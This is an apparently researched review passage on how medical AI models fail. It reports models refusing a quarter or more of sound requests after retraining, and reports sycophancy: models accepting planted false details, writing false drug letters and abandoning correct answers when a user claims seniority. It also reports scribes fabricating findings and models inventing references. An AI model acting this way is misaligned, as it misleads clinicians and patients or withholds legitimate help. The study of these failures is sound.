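Because the error was planted, graders know which detail is false, but someone still has to classify replies like the last one, which both questions the test and relies on it. It is also generous to count a reply as catching the error when it never mentions it. A doctor who received the fourth reply would treat the patient properly but never learn that something was wrong with the laboratory report. The first reply fails even though an infected joint is the right thing to suspect, so the share of replies that accept the false detail isn't the share that give harmful advice.

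Omar and colleagues ran the vignettes again with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Eyal Klang, a senior author, says the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the mean error rate fell from 66% to 44%, a drop of one third. GPT-4o improved most clearly, from 53% to 23%, while the average for the other five models fell from about 69% to about 48%.

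Every vignette contained a planted error, so a model that challenged everything it read would have scored perfectly. A hospital considering the warning would also want to know how often it makes a model doubt genuine results. Measuring that requires including vignettes with no errors and counting the false alarms.

Lowering the temperature made no real difference, as would be expected if going along with the false detail was already the most probable response.

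*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of that preprint, puts the rate at 65% without a warning and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 therefore did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. It could apparently identify most of the suspect terms, so the 65% would reflect going along with the user more than a lack of knowledge. But the warning may instead have made GPT-5 treat everything as suspect, which only a test with error-free vignettes could rule out.

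### Requests that contradict what a model can recall

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, isolated it by using facts the models could already recall. They chose 50 drugs, from very common to rare, that each have one brand name and one generic name. In earlier work, the same models had matched such names almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues then asked the models for a persuasive letter telling people that the drug under one name had new side effects and to take it under the other name instead. The letter can't be true, because both names refer to the same drug.

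GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, Llama 3 8B with 47 and Llama 3 70B with 29. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When also told to recall how the two names were related, each refused 47 and explained why. That second instruction works only if the prompt writer already knows which fact is at issue, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't cover every illogical request.

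A request for a letter is a hard test, because a model that writes an untrue letter may be treating the request as a writing exercise, as it would a request for advertising copy. Chen and colleagues give the example of a patient who innocently asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, not realising that they are the same drug. That patient wants information, and a model might be more likely to correct a question than to refuse a writing task.

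Further training had a larger effect than the hints. After training on 300 examples of good refusals, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples, up from 12 before. Llama 3 8B went from 30 to 99. Unlike the vignette study, Chen and colleagues also tested the retrained models on 20 sound requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues don't consider this over-refusal, because the models gave reasonable explanations. Still, turning down a quarter or more of legitimate requests would be a serious problem in a working system, although 20 requests are too few to measure the refusal rate well.

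Users can also pressure a model into abandoning a correct answer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a 2026 review, describes a test called EchoBench, in which a confident user asserts something that a medical image contradicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Claiming to be a senior physician was the most effective tactic, which is worrying because senior physicians are among the intended users.

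### Repeats in 2026

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models in May and June 2026. Forty-five contained an invention, such as a nonexistent bracket system or treatment protocol. The invention was the subject of 20 questions and a detail in the other 25, which were otherwise realistic. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, so they are older than the test dates.

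Allaf and Ozcan separated errors that could change a patient's treatment from errors that only make a claim harder to verify. Treatment-changing errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a false detail and in 1.8% of answers to the other questions. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which allowed a fabricated protocol to be counted only when the question contained a false detail. Hiding the false detail in a realistic question made little difference: the rate was 24.8% for hidden details and 29.0% for open ones.

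Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 19 of its 45 answers to the planted questions, and Llama 3.3 did so in 4. However, the five models' rates of treatment-changing errors across all 100 questions ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably after Allaf and Ozcan corrected for the number of comparisons.

A question can also rest on a false premise because something is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, July 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini received medical questions without the accompanying images. In 18% of cases, the models invented a diagnosis using assumptions about the patient's demographic group. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reports that researchers call a convincing description of an absent image a "mirage".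 Forgetting to attach a scan is an ordinary mistake, so this test can reveal the same weakness without made-up medical details.

### False advice in discharge notes and on Reddit

In February 2026, Omar's group published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which used three kinds of text containing falsehoods. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists these as real hospital discharge summaries with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short vignettes written by physicians. In one altered summary, the false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. Mount Sinai's release reports nine models and more than a million prompts, but Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports 20 models and over three million prompts. Each case appeared once in neutral wording and ten more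 times with a logical fallacy added, which HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes as a subtle appeal to emotion, popular opinion or trust in authority.

According to Particle News, the models failed to challenge about 9% of false claims in casual language and about 46% in clinical language. Klang concluded that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The study's design suggests that the two figures come mainly from the Reddit posts and the discharge summaries. If so, they don't establish Klang's conclusion, because those texts differ in content as well as style. Many web pages debunk popular health myths, so the models' training data probably included the corrections, but nobody had published a correction of advice that the researchers had just made up. Isolating the effect of style would require writing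 the same false claim in both styles.

Planting bad advice is more realistic than planting an invented disease, but it makes scoring less certain. A scorer needs medical knowledge to decide that cold milk is the wrong advice for a bleeding oesophagus, but not to score a reply that explains quendolase, which doesn't exist.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces a Lancet comment, reports that GPT-4o was the least susceptible model and that models with extra medical training did worse. On a different set of tasks, Kim and colleagues also found that medical models did worse.

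### A disease invented for the literature

A chatbot can also pick up a falsehood from published papers rather than from a user's question. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two preprints about it online. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a clear case that people could trace through the whole system.

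She left plenty of clues for human readers. She points out in Nature's 2026 report, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, that no eye condition would be called a "mania", which is a psychiatric term. The supposed author worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, neither of which exists. Even so, Smithsonian Magazine reports that Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a condition by April 2024. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine sources in the journal Cureus, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light.

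Copilot could search the web, so it may have found the preprints through Bing instead of learning about them in training. If so, its answer accurately reported a real page, and a checker like SourceCheckup would have passed it. Kalai and Vempala's definition requires only that the training documents support a statement, so a model trained on the preprints wouldn't be hallucinating either. The mistake was trusting a poor source, and the Cureus paper made the same mistake. The published examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

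### Invented diseases and real records

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review from May 2026, classes the 300-vignette study as not mimicking real use because it depends on intentional misrepresentation. Doctors seldom write about diseases that don't exist, but Medical Economics reports the argument, in the study's defense, that a typo, a misheard symptom or a copy-forward error could mislead a model in the same way. A copy-forward error occurs when a clinician pastes text from an old note into a new one where it is no longer true.

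Some of these errors resemble invented terms such as "quendolase". A misspelt drug name or a test name garbled by dictation software also refers to nothing. Most copying errors instead put something real in the wrong place, such as last year's potassium level or a drug the patient has stopped taking. A model can find these mistakes only by comparing the entry with the rest of the record. If nothing in the record contradicts the entry, a careful doctor would accept it too. Models may accept such errors more or less often than they accept invented terms.

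How often errors occur matters as well. In Allaf and Ozcan's test, 13.0% of all answers contained an error that could change treatment, but nearly half the questions had an invention in them. If only one question in 20 did, and the two rates stayed the same, the overall figure would be

0.05 × 26.7% + 0.95 × 1.8% = 3.0%.

Allaf and Ozcan warn that their rates do not show how often chatbots hallucinate in ordinary use, and the same caution applies to the 66% rate in the vignette study.

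Mount Sinai proposes fake terms as a simple stress test before a hospital puts a system into use, and they suit this purpose because they are easy to create and score. A test closer to daily work would start with wrong entries that staff had found and corrected. The tester would put those errors back, mix the altered records with untouched ones, and count missed errors and false alarms. Clinicians could read the same records for comparison, since physicians also miss errors planted in an AI's advice.

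## Notes and summaries written from patient records

When a model summarises a patient's record or drafts a note from a recorded consultation, researchers can check each sentence of the output against the same source the model used. They can also check the source against the output to count omissions. Omissions are much harder to count in an answer to a general medical question, because nobody has a complete list of what the answer should contain.

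Many such notes now come from AI scribes, products that record a consultation and use a language model to draft the note, which the clinician then checks and signs.

### Sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock primary care visits with actors as patients. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the procedure between experiments. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two comparing each note to its transcript. They marked unsupported sentences in the note and relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

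| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. Others mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause nobody had mentioned. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them are major. This is true when comparing individual errors, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

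A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but doctors sign whole notes. If every sentence has the same chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ = 0.36.

The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, so about one in three notes of that length would contain a hallucination. For major hallucinations alone, the figure is 18%.

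The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because a prompt or consultation that causes one error will often cause several. In one experiment, 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. If errors cluster like this, fewer than 36% of notes are affected, but those notes contain more errors each.

The 1.47% figure also pools several experiments rather than measuring a single system. The 450 notes come from 18 experiments of 25 notes each, so they must include one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and another in which the model had to repair a faulty note.

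*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The low end matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so much of the range could come from differences in the unit used to calculate the rate. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Changing the prompt

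Asgari and colleagues used these counts to compare prompts. The table shows three of their experiments, with 25 notes in each.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: structured prompt with more detailed rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The prompt in Experiment 8 told GPT-4 to include every important negative finding, such as the absence of fever, to record whether the patient had drug allergies, and to keep symptoms out of the examination findings. It also used a different template and dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance, since two equally good prompts would split five errors at least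 that unevenly 38% of the time. The fall in omissions is less likely to be due to chance.

Adding a step that sounds careful can make a note less accurate. In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them, and every kind of error increased. This is plausibly because the second step used only those facts, so it couldn't recover anything the first step had lost or distorted.

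In another series, GPT-4 wrote its notes in fixed fields for medical record software. Over several revisions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations fell only from four to three. Asgari and colleagues revised these prompts in response to errors on a small set of mock consultations, so the best results may not carry over to real consultations.

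All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe. They say their best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But that study used different graders and rules. Their Experiment 17 is a fairer comparison, because clinicians wrote notes from transcripts and those notes got the same kind of check as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's.

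### Errors in physicians' own summaries

Williams and colleagues (2025) measured this human baseline on real records in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened in hospital. The researchers chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each summary from the notes made during the stay. They already had the physician's original version for each stay.

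Two hospital physicians independently checked both versions against the full set of notes, without being told which was which, and a third person merged their lists of errors. The averages per summary were as follows.

| Type of error | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

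The physicians' summaries contained about 31 hallucinations per 100 summaries, compared with 23 for the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians would therefore also fail a standard that allowed no hallucinations. More than 80% of the model's extra errors were omissions, so counting only hallucinations would have missed most of the model's disadvantage.

Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the physicians' hallucinations were true. A doctor writing a discharge summary may know something that isn't in the notes, such as what the patient said that morning, whereas the model had only the notes to draw on.

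The reviewers also rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The average was 1.35 for the model's errors and 1.34 for the physicians'. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm, and ten of these eleven were omissions. The average harm score per summary was higher for the model, at 0.84 against 0.36 for the physicians, probably because the model's summaries had more errors.

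Twenty-two physicians, including some who receive such summaries in primary care and nursing facilities, rated the overall quality of the summaries. They gave the model's summaries 3.67 out of 5 and the physician-written ones 3.77, and showed no clear preference for either. They found the model's summaries more concise but less comprehensive.

A Dutch academic hospital found the same trade-off in April 2025 with a tool built into its record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The tool's summaries were more concise, less complete and about equally correct, with a median correctness score of 5 out of 5 for both. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the tool's. They rejected nine of the tool's summaries outright,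 about 3%, which is too few to show up in the median score.

Physicians' notes from consultations also contain hallucinations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a scribe company's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its product's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

### Inference or invention

These counts all depend on what "supported" means, because doctors' notes reword and interpret what patients say. A patient says that it hurts after meals and the doctor writes "postprandial pain", or the patient describes symptoms and the doctor writes a diagnosis that neither of them said aloud.

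In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that strict checking counts this kind of sound clinical reasoning as hallucination. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software, so they have an interest in lower hallucination rates. They studied SOAP notes, a standard clinical format that records what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan.

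A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 transcripts, and a model grader checked them twice. In the first check, the grader had to flag every claim the transcript didn't state directly. In the second, it accepted medical synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences, and could look up terms and drug names in medical databases. The hallucination rate was 35.2% in the first check and 9.1% in the second. Human annotators put it at 10.4%.

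The main example is a man with burning pain in his upper stomach who has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months. His doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis.

| Claim in a note | Basis in the conversation | Strict rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes lisinopril | He says he takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucination | Supported |
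| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen use and the test ordered | Hallucination | Supported |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | None | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Allergy to sulfonamides | He reports an allergy to penicillin only | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The first row is hard to dispute, and a checker that rejects it is wrong. Peptic ulcer disease is harder to judge. A clinician could reasonably infer it, but the note will carry this doctor's signature, and this doctor may have been keeping an open mind until the test results came back. A claim that ibuprofen caused the ulcer would also have counted as a hallucination for Asgari and colleagues, since the doctor never said so.

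The sample note that Vachhani and colleagues print gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years, but neither figure is in the transcript. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the model seems to have assumed that he smoked one pack a day. Doctors use pack-years to decide who needs lung cancer screening, so the figure matters even though it looks like a routine translation into medical terms. The published list of examples from this case doesn't mention either error.

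The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the grader and the human annotators could have flagged different claims and still reached nearly the same average. The experiment does show that changing the rules can change the measured rate almost fourfold for the same notes.

### Testing scribes on the market

Fox and colleagues found an even larger effect when they tested three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products, which produced 565 notes. Language models then searched the notes for possible errors of all kinds, including omissions, and kept 5,898 that seemed important. Two models from different developers tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

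Two of the scribes recorded, in notes of telephone consultations, physical examinations that never took place. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe connected to the patient's record would probably have had the name. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

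Fox and colleagues then re-examined about a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if the models could defensibly do so. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. One of the original models upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the full strict procedure to 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

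Clinicians' judgements suggest that the strict count is too low. A physician author confirmed 20 of 21 errors from the strict list and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12, but they also accepted all 13 errors that the strict procedure had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict procedure discards many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them. A hospital therefore can't reliably compare two scribes using error rates from different reviewers who worked to different instructions.

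Public bodies have tested more products, but on less material. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribes for health-care providers to buy. Every company received the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes.

- Nine of the 20 scribes fabricated information. Some notes said that the doctor had found no masses or had ordered blood tests, neither of which was in the recordings.
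- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These figures count products with an error in at least one of two notes, so they aren't rates per note. If every note had the same independent chance of containing a fabrication, nine products in 20 would correspond to about 26% of notes. But with only two recordings, a single drug name that was hard to hear could have caused errors in many products at once. On the other hand, the companies produced the notes unobserved, and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

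The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the score Ontario used to approve companies, while a business presence in the province counted for 30%. A scribe could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that these tools change quickly.

The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes written by AI scribes with notes written by clinicians. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the results in the April issue of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, The Hospitalist reports. According to NEJM Clinician, 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the same audio recording of each of five simulated primary care visits, and six raters scored every note without knowing its author. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a visit about back pain,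 where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' averaged 20.3, according to HealthDay.

The score covers ten aspects of quality, including organisation and usefulness, so it doesn't measure hallucination. Some recordings were difficult on purpose, with accented speech, background noise or masks. The scribes would probably do better in a quiet room, but many clinics are noisy. The clinicians may also have written more careful notes for the study than they would at the end of a busy day.

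None of these tests followed a note into the patient's record after a clinician had corrected it. The randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* studied two scribes in daily use from November 2024 to January 2025. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those using DAX Copilot showed no significant change. But the trial assessed accuracy only through surveys. The time saving is hard to interpret, because doctors would also save time by signing drafts without reading them.

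Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors should review each note, but the Auditor General found that they were not required to confirm in the software that they had. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. She counts 27 scribes in use and says that none is regulated as a medical device. This appears to conflict with the Ontario Auditor General's account that the National Health Service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as low-risk medical devices.

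Some errors remain after a clinician signs the document. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a statement in a medical letter that she had used psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. Patients who read their letters can catch a false statement about drug use, but they are much less likely to notice a missing test result or a wrong dose.

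## Research articles drafted by language models

A model that drafts a research article can make errors when it cites earlier work, reports what that work found, or describes the authors' own methods and results. Some of these errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model drafts an article on the invented blood pressure trial described earlier, in which 412 adults took a new drug or a placebo for 12 weeks.

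| Fault | Example in the draft | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A citation to an earlier trial that nobody ran | A search for the title |
| Invented data or method | "Nurses took three readings at each visit", when they took one | The trial's own records |
| Distorted finding from another paper | A small pilot study cited as proof that the drug prevents strokes | The cited paper |
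| Distorted finding from the trial itself | "The drug is a safe long-term treatment" | The article's own results, if they are accurate |

Peer reviewers can catch an invented reference in a minute, and a distorted finding if they read the cited paper. But they seldom see a study's records, so they will usually miss invented data unless the data contradict something else in the article.

### The first experiments

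In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a team in Chicago gave it the titles of 50 new papers from five leading medical journals and asked for an abstract of each (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*). ChatGPT couldn't open the papers, so it made up every result. Four members of the team then read 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were generated. They recognised 34 of the 50 generated abstracts and mistook 7 of the 50 real ones for generated.

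The reviewers relied mostly on style, and described the abstracts they suspected as vague and formulaic. The numbers offered few clues, because ChatGPT invented large groups of patients for common diseases and small groups for rare ones. Its group sizes correlated closely with the real ones (0.76 on a logarithmic scale). A reader who checks only whether the figures look reasonable will therefore miss this kind of invention.

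A model that is given the paper does not have to invent its content. For *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, another early test, researchers gave an application built on ChatGPT the full text of 30 papers without their abstracts. Eight experts who did not know the source of each abstract rated the quality of the generated ones 4.72 out of 10 and the real ones 8.09. The gap was large for abstracts written as a single block and minimal for those with four set subheadings, so much of it may have come from organisation rather than errors.

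The ChatGPT of early 2023 could introduce errors into a text even when given the correct facts. In *The Readiness of ChatGPT to Write Scientific Case Reports Independently*, Buholayka, Zouabi and Tadinada (2023) gave it a finished draft about a 65-year-old woman with a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and asked for a better version. When they told it not to depart from the text, it changed the patient's sex, the order of events and the diagnosis. It then described the original patient as a 45-year-old with a blood clot in the lungs. In another conversation, it supplied references with false DOIs. Buholayka and colleagues noticed the changes to the case because they had the original draft, but a reviewer with only the new version would have read a coherent, false report.

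### Reviews written with and without GPT-4

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles* (Kacena, Plotkin and Fehrenbacher, 2024) describes a larger experiment at Indiana University. Between April and August 2023, the group set out to write three review articles on each of three topics in bone research. For each topic, people drafted one article, GPT-4 drafted the second using its own outline and mostly its training data, and GPT-4 drafted the third using the outline and papers the human authors had put together. The researchers then checked and edited every draft until it was fit to publish, and recorded their hours.

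| Topic | Human draft | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with papers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and bone | 78 hours | 36 hours, 44% of references wrong | 65 hours, 9% wrong |
| Nerves and fracture healing | 168 hours | 118 hours, 78% wrong | 165 hours, 14% wrong |
| COVID-19 and bone | 115 hours | Abandoned, 71% wrong | 219 hours, 20% wrong |

The hours cover the whole process, while the percentages describe the first draft. The group abandoned the GPT-4-only COVID-19 review because nearly all the literature was newer than the model's training data.

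The hours are a weak guide to how much time GPT-4 saved, because the people doing the work differed in experience. Margetts, Karnik and colleagues report in *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* (2024) that a research faculty member who knew the subject produced the 36-hour article, while medical students wrote the first drafts of the other two on that topic. The difference was reversed for COVID-19, where an experienced postdoctoral researcher wrote the human version and a medical student handled the assisted one. Supplying GPT-4 with the papers saved very little time on fracture healing. In the discussion section of *Using AI to Write a Review Article* (2024), Nazzal, Morris and colleagues state that both AI versions saved more than 35 hours, but their table gives a saving of 3.3 hours for the assisted one.

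Researchers sorted the reference errors in two drafts by type. The COVID-19 draft by GPT-4 alone had 113 references, of which 19 were to papers that did not exist, 31 had metadata errors and 30 were to real papers that did not match the sentence citing them. In the fracture draft, 43 of 55 references were wrong. Six of these were to papers that did not exist, and the other 37 did not match their sentences. Searching for every title would have exposed 25 of the 123 wrong references in the two drafts, about one in five. Finding most of the others required opening the paper or comparing the citation details.

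GPT-4 had little opportunity to invent references when it was given the papers, but it still misreported what they said. Awosanya, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article*, describe a passage on animal experiments in which GPT-4 cited a real study but reported that its result agreed with the others, when the study had found something different.

Plagiarism software also matched more of the assisted drafts' text to existing sources, between 25% and 39%, compared with 2% to 10% for the human drafts. Nazzal and colleagues counted copied passages as wrong references, so the 14% in their assisted draft isn't a rate of false or unsupported statements. The project did not report how many references were wrong in the human first drafts, so readers can compare the two ways of using GPT-4 on this measure but can't tell how much worse either was than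 people.

### Updating a cancer guideline

Drafting a clinical guideline is a harder test, because the author has to decide how strong the evidence is and what doctors should do. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) set this task when the answer was not available online. Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the German-speaking blood and cancer specialists' societies, was about to replace its 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of uncommon blood cancers. The guideline committee had worked on the new version since February 2024 and kept its drafts confidential until publication in October 2025.

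In August 2025, Knauer and colleagues gave the 2021 guideline text to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, both in deep research modes that could search the web. They asked each model, in German, to look for trials, drug approvals and international guidelines that had appeared since June 2021 and to propose changes section by section. Each proposal had to include study details, citations, a level of evidence and the consequence for the guideline.

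After the new guideline came out, two specialists listed 30 substantive changes in it and scored how many the models had predicted in their drafts. The OpenAI model predicted 11 in full and 2 in part (40%), and Gemini predicted 10 in full and 2 in part (37%). A third doctor, who did not know which model had written which draft, reached nearly the same totals. Both models did fairly well on new drugs and poorly on diagnosis, and neither predicted any of the four changes to radiotherapy.

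A missed change is an omission, and a committee can reasonably leave out a suggestion that is sound. The false statements are a separate matter. Knauer and colleagues found 62 errors in the OpenAI model's draft and 36 in Gemini's, which they sorted into six classes:

- overstated evidence
- oversimplification
- wrong regulatory status, such as the wrong approval for a drug
- citation errors, such as the wrong author or date for a real study
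- fabricated studies
- wrong data from a real study.

The OpenAI model's draft contained 12 fabricated studies and 15 cases of wrong data. Some wrong-data errors are what the researchers call chimeras, in which the results of one real trial appear under the name of another. A chimera is harder to catch than a fabricated study because the trial and the numbers are both real, so a specialist who half remembers the literature might recognise both and approve the sentence.

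Knauer and colleagues used "hallucination" only for the 12 fabricated studies. Under a broader definition, most of the 62 errors would count.

Both models overstated the evidence. They described modest effects as practice-changing, and Gemini in particular treated early trial results as enough to make a drug standard care. Both predicted that newer treatments would replace older ones where the committee listed them as alternatives. For example, the drafts replaced the older chemotherapy CHOP with a newer combination containing brentuximab vedotin, while the committee kept both as options. Although the guideline was for German-speaking countries, the drafts also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as current standard care. About a fifth of each model's sources were news reports, which may have contributed to the tone.

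To catch these errors, a reader needs to know about the other treatments and what local regulators have approved. Someone who looks up a small early trial will find that it exists and that the drug helped some patients, but can't judge from the paper alone whether that justifies a recommendation.

### Why a model that can read a trial misreports it in a draft

Knauer and colleagues also tested the models on a narrower task, giving each the names of 80 landmark cancer studies and asking it to fill in fields such as the authors, the number of patients and the main results. With search, the OpenAI model filled 99.2% of the fields correctly and Gemini 94.8%. Both were less accurate in the guideline drafts, where the OpenAI model reported 16 of 26 trial outcomes correctly (61.5%) and Gemini 20 of 23 (87%).

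The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of combining many sources in a long text, and suggest that accuracy declines as the text goes on. In the OpenAI model's draft, 11 of 13 outcomes were right in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one document whose two halves cover different aspects of the disease.

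Differences in the material and the marking must also explain some of the gap between the two tasks. The 80 studies were famous, many of the fields were as simple as a journal's name, and nearly correct answers earned half a point. In the drafts, an outcome counted only if the number and its clinical context were both exactly right. For a fair comparison, the models would have had to extract the same lymphoma outcomes one at a time.

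*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), however, concludes that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at structured extraction from single biomedical papers, and that the larger models rarely hallucinated. The models were weaker at criticizing methods and detecting contradictions, both of which guideline authors need to do.

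The lymphoma study has no human error rate either, because it used the committee's text as the standard. Guidelines written by people do contain mistakes, however. The researchers had the two models check 28 published Onkopedia guidelines and confirmed several errors, including one in a formula that doctors use to estimate risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia.

### From a sample to everyone

A summary can distort a study without misstating any fact about it. The invented trial's abstract might read, "Among 412 adults with high blood pressure, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mm Hg more than placebo over 12 weeks." If a model shortens this to "The drug lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension," the claim also covers teenagers, pregnant women and people who take the drug for ten years, none of whom were in the trial. It reads like an ordinary summary, and readers can see what is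 missing only by checking the abstract.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models overgeneralise research findings, using 4,900 summaries by ten models, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: a claim about a whole category without a number ("statins help patients"), a result in the present tense, and a recommendation to act. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained one of these and its source did not.

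In March 2025, the newer models summarised 100 abstracts from medical journals. Twenty of the abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, both after a simple request and after a prompt with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
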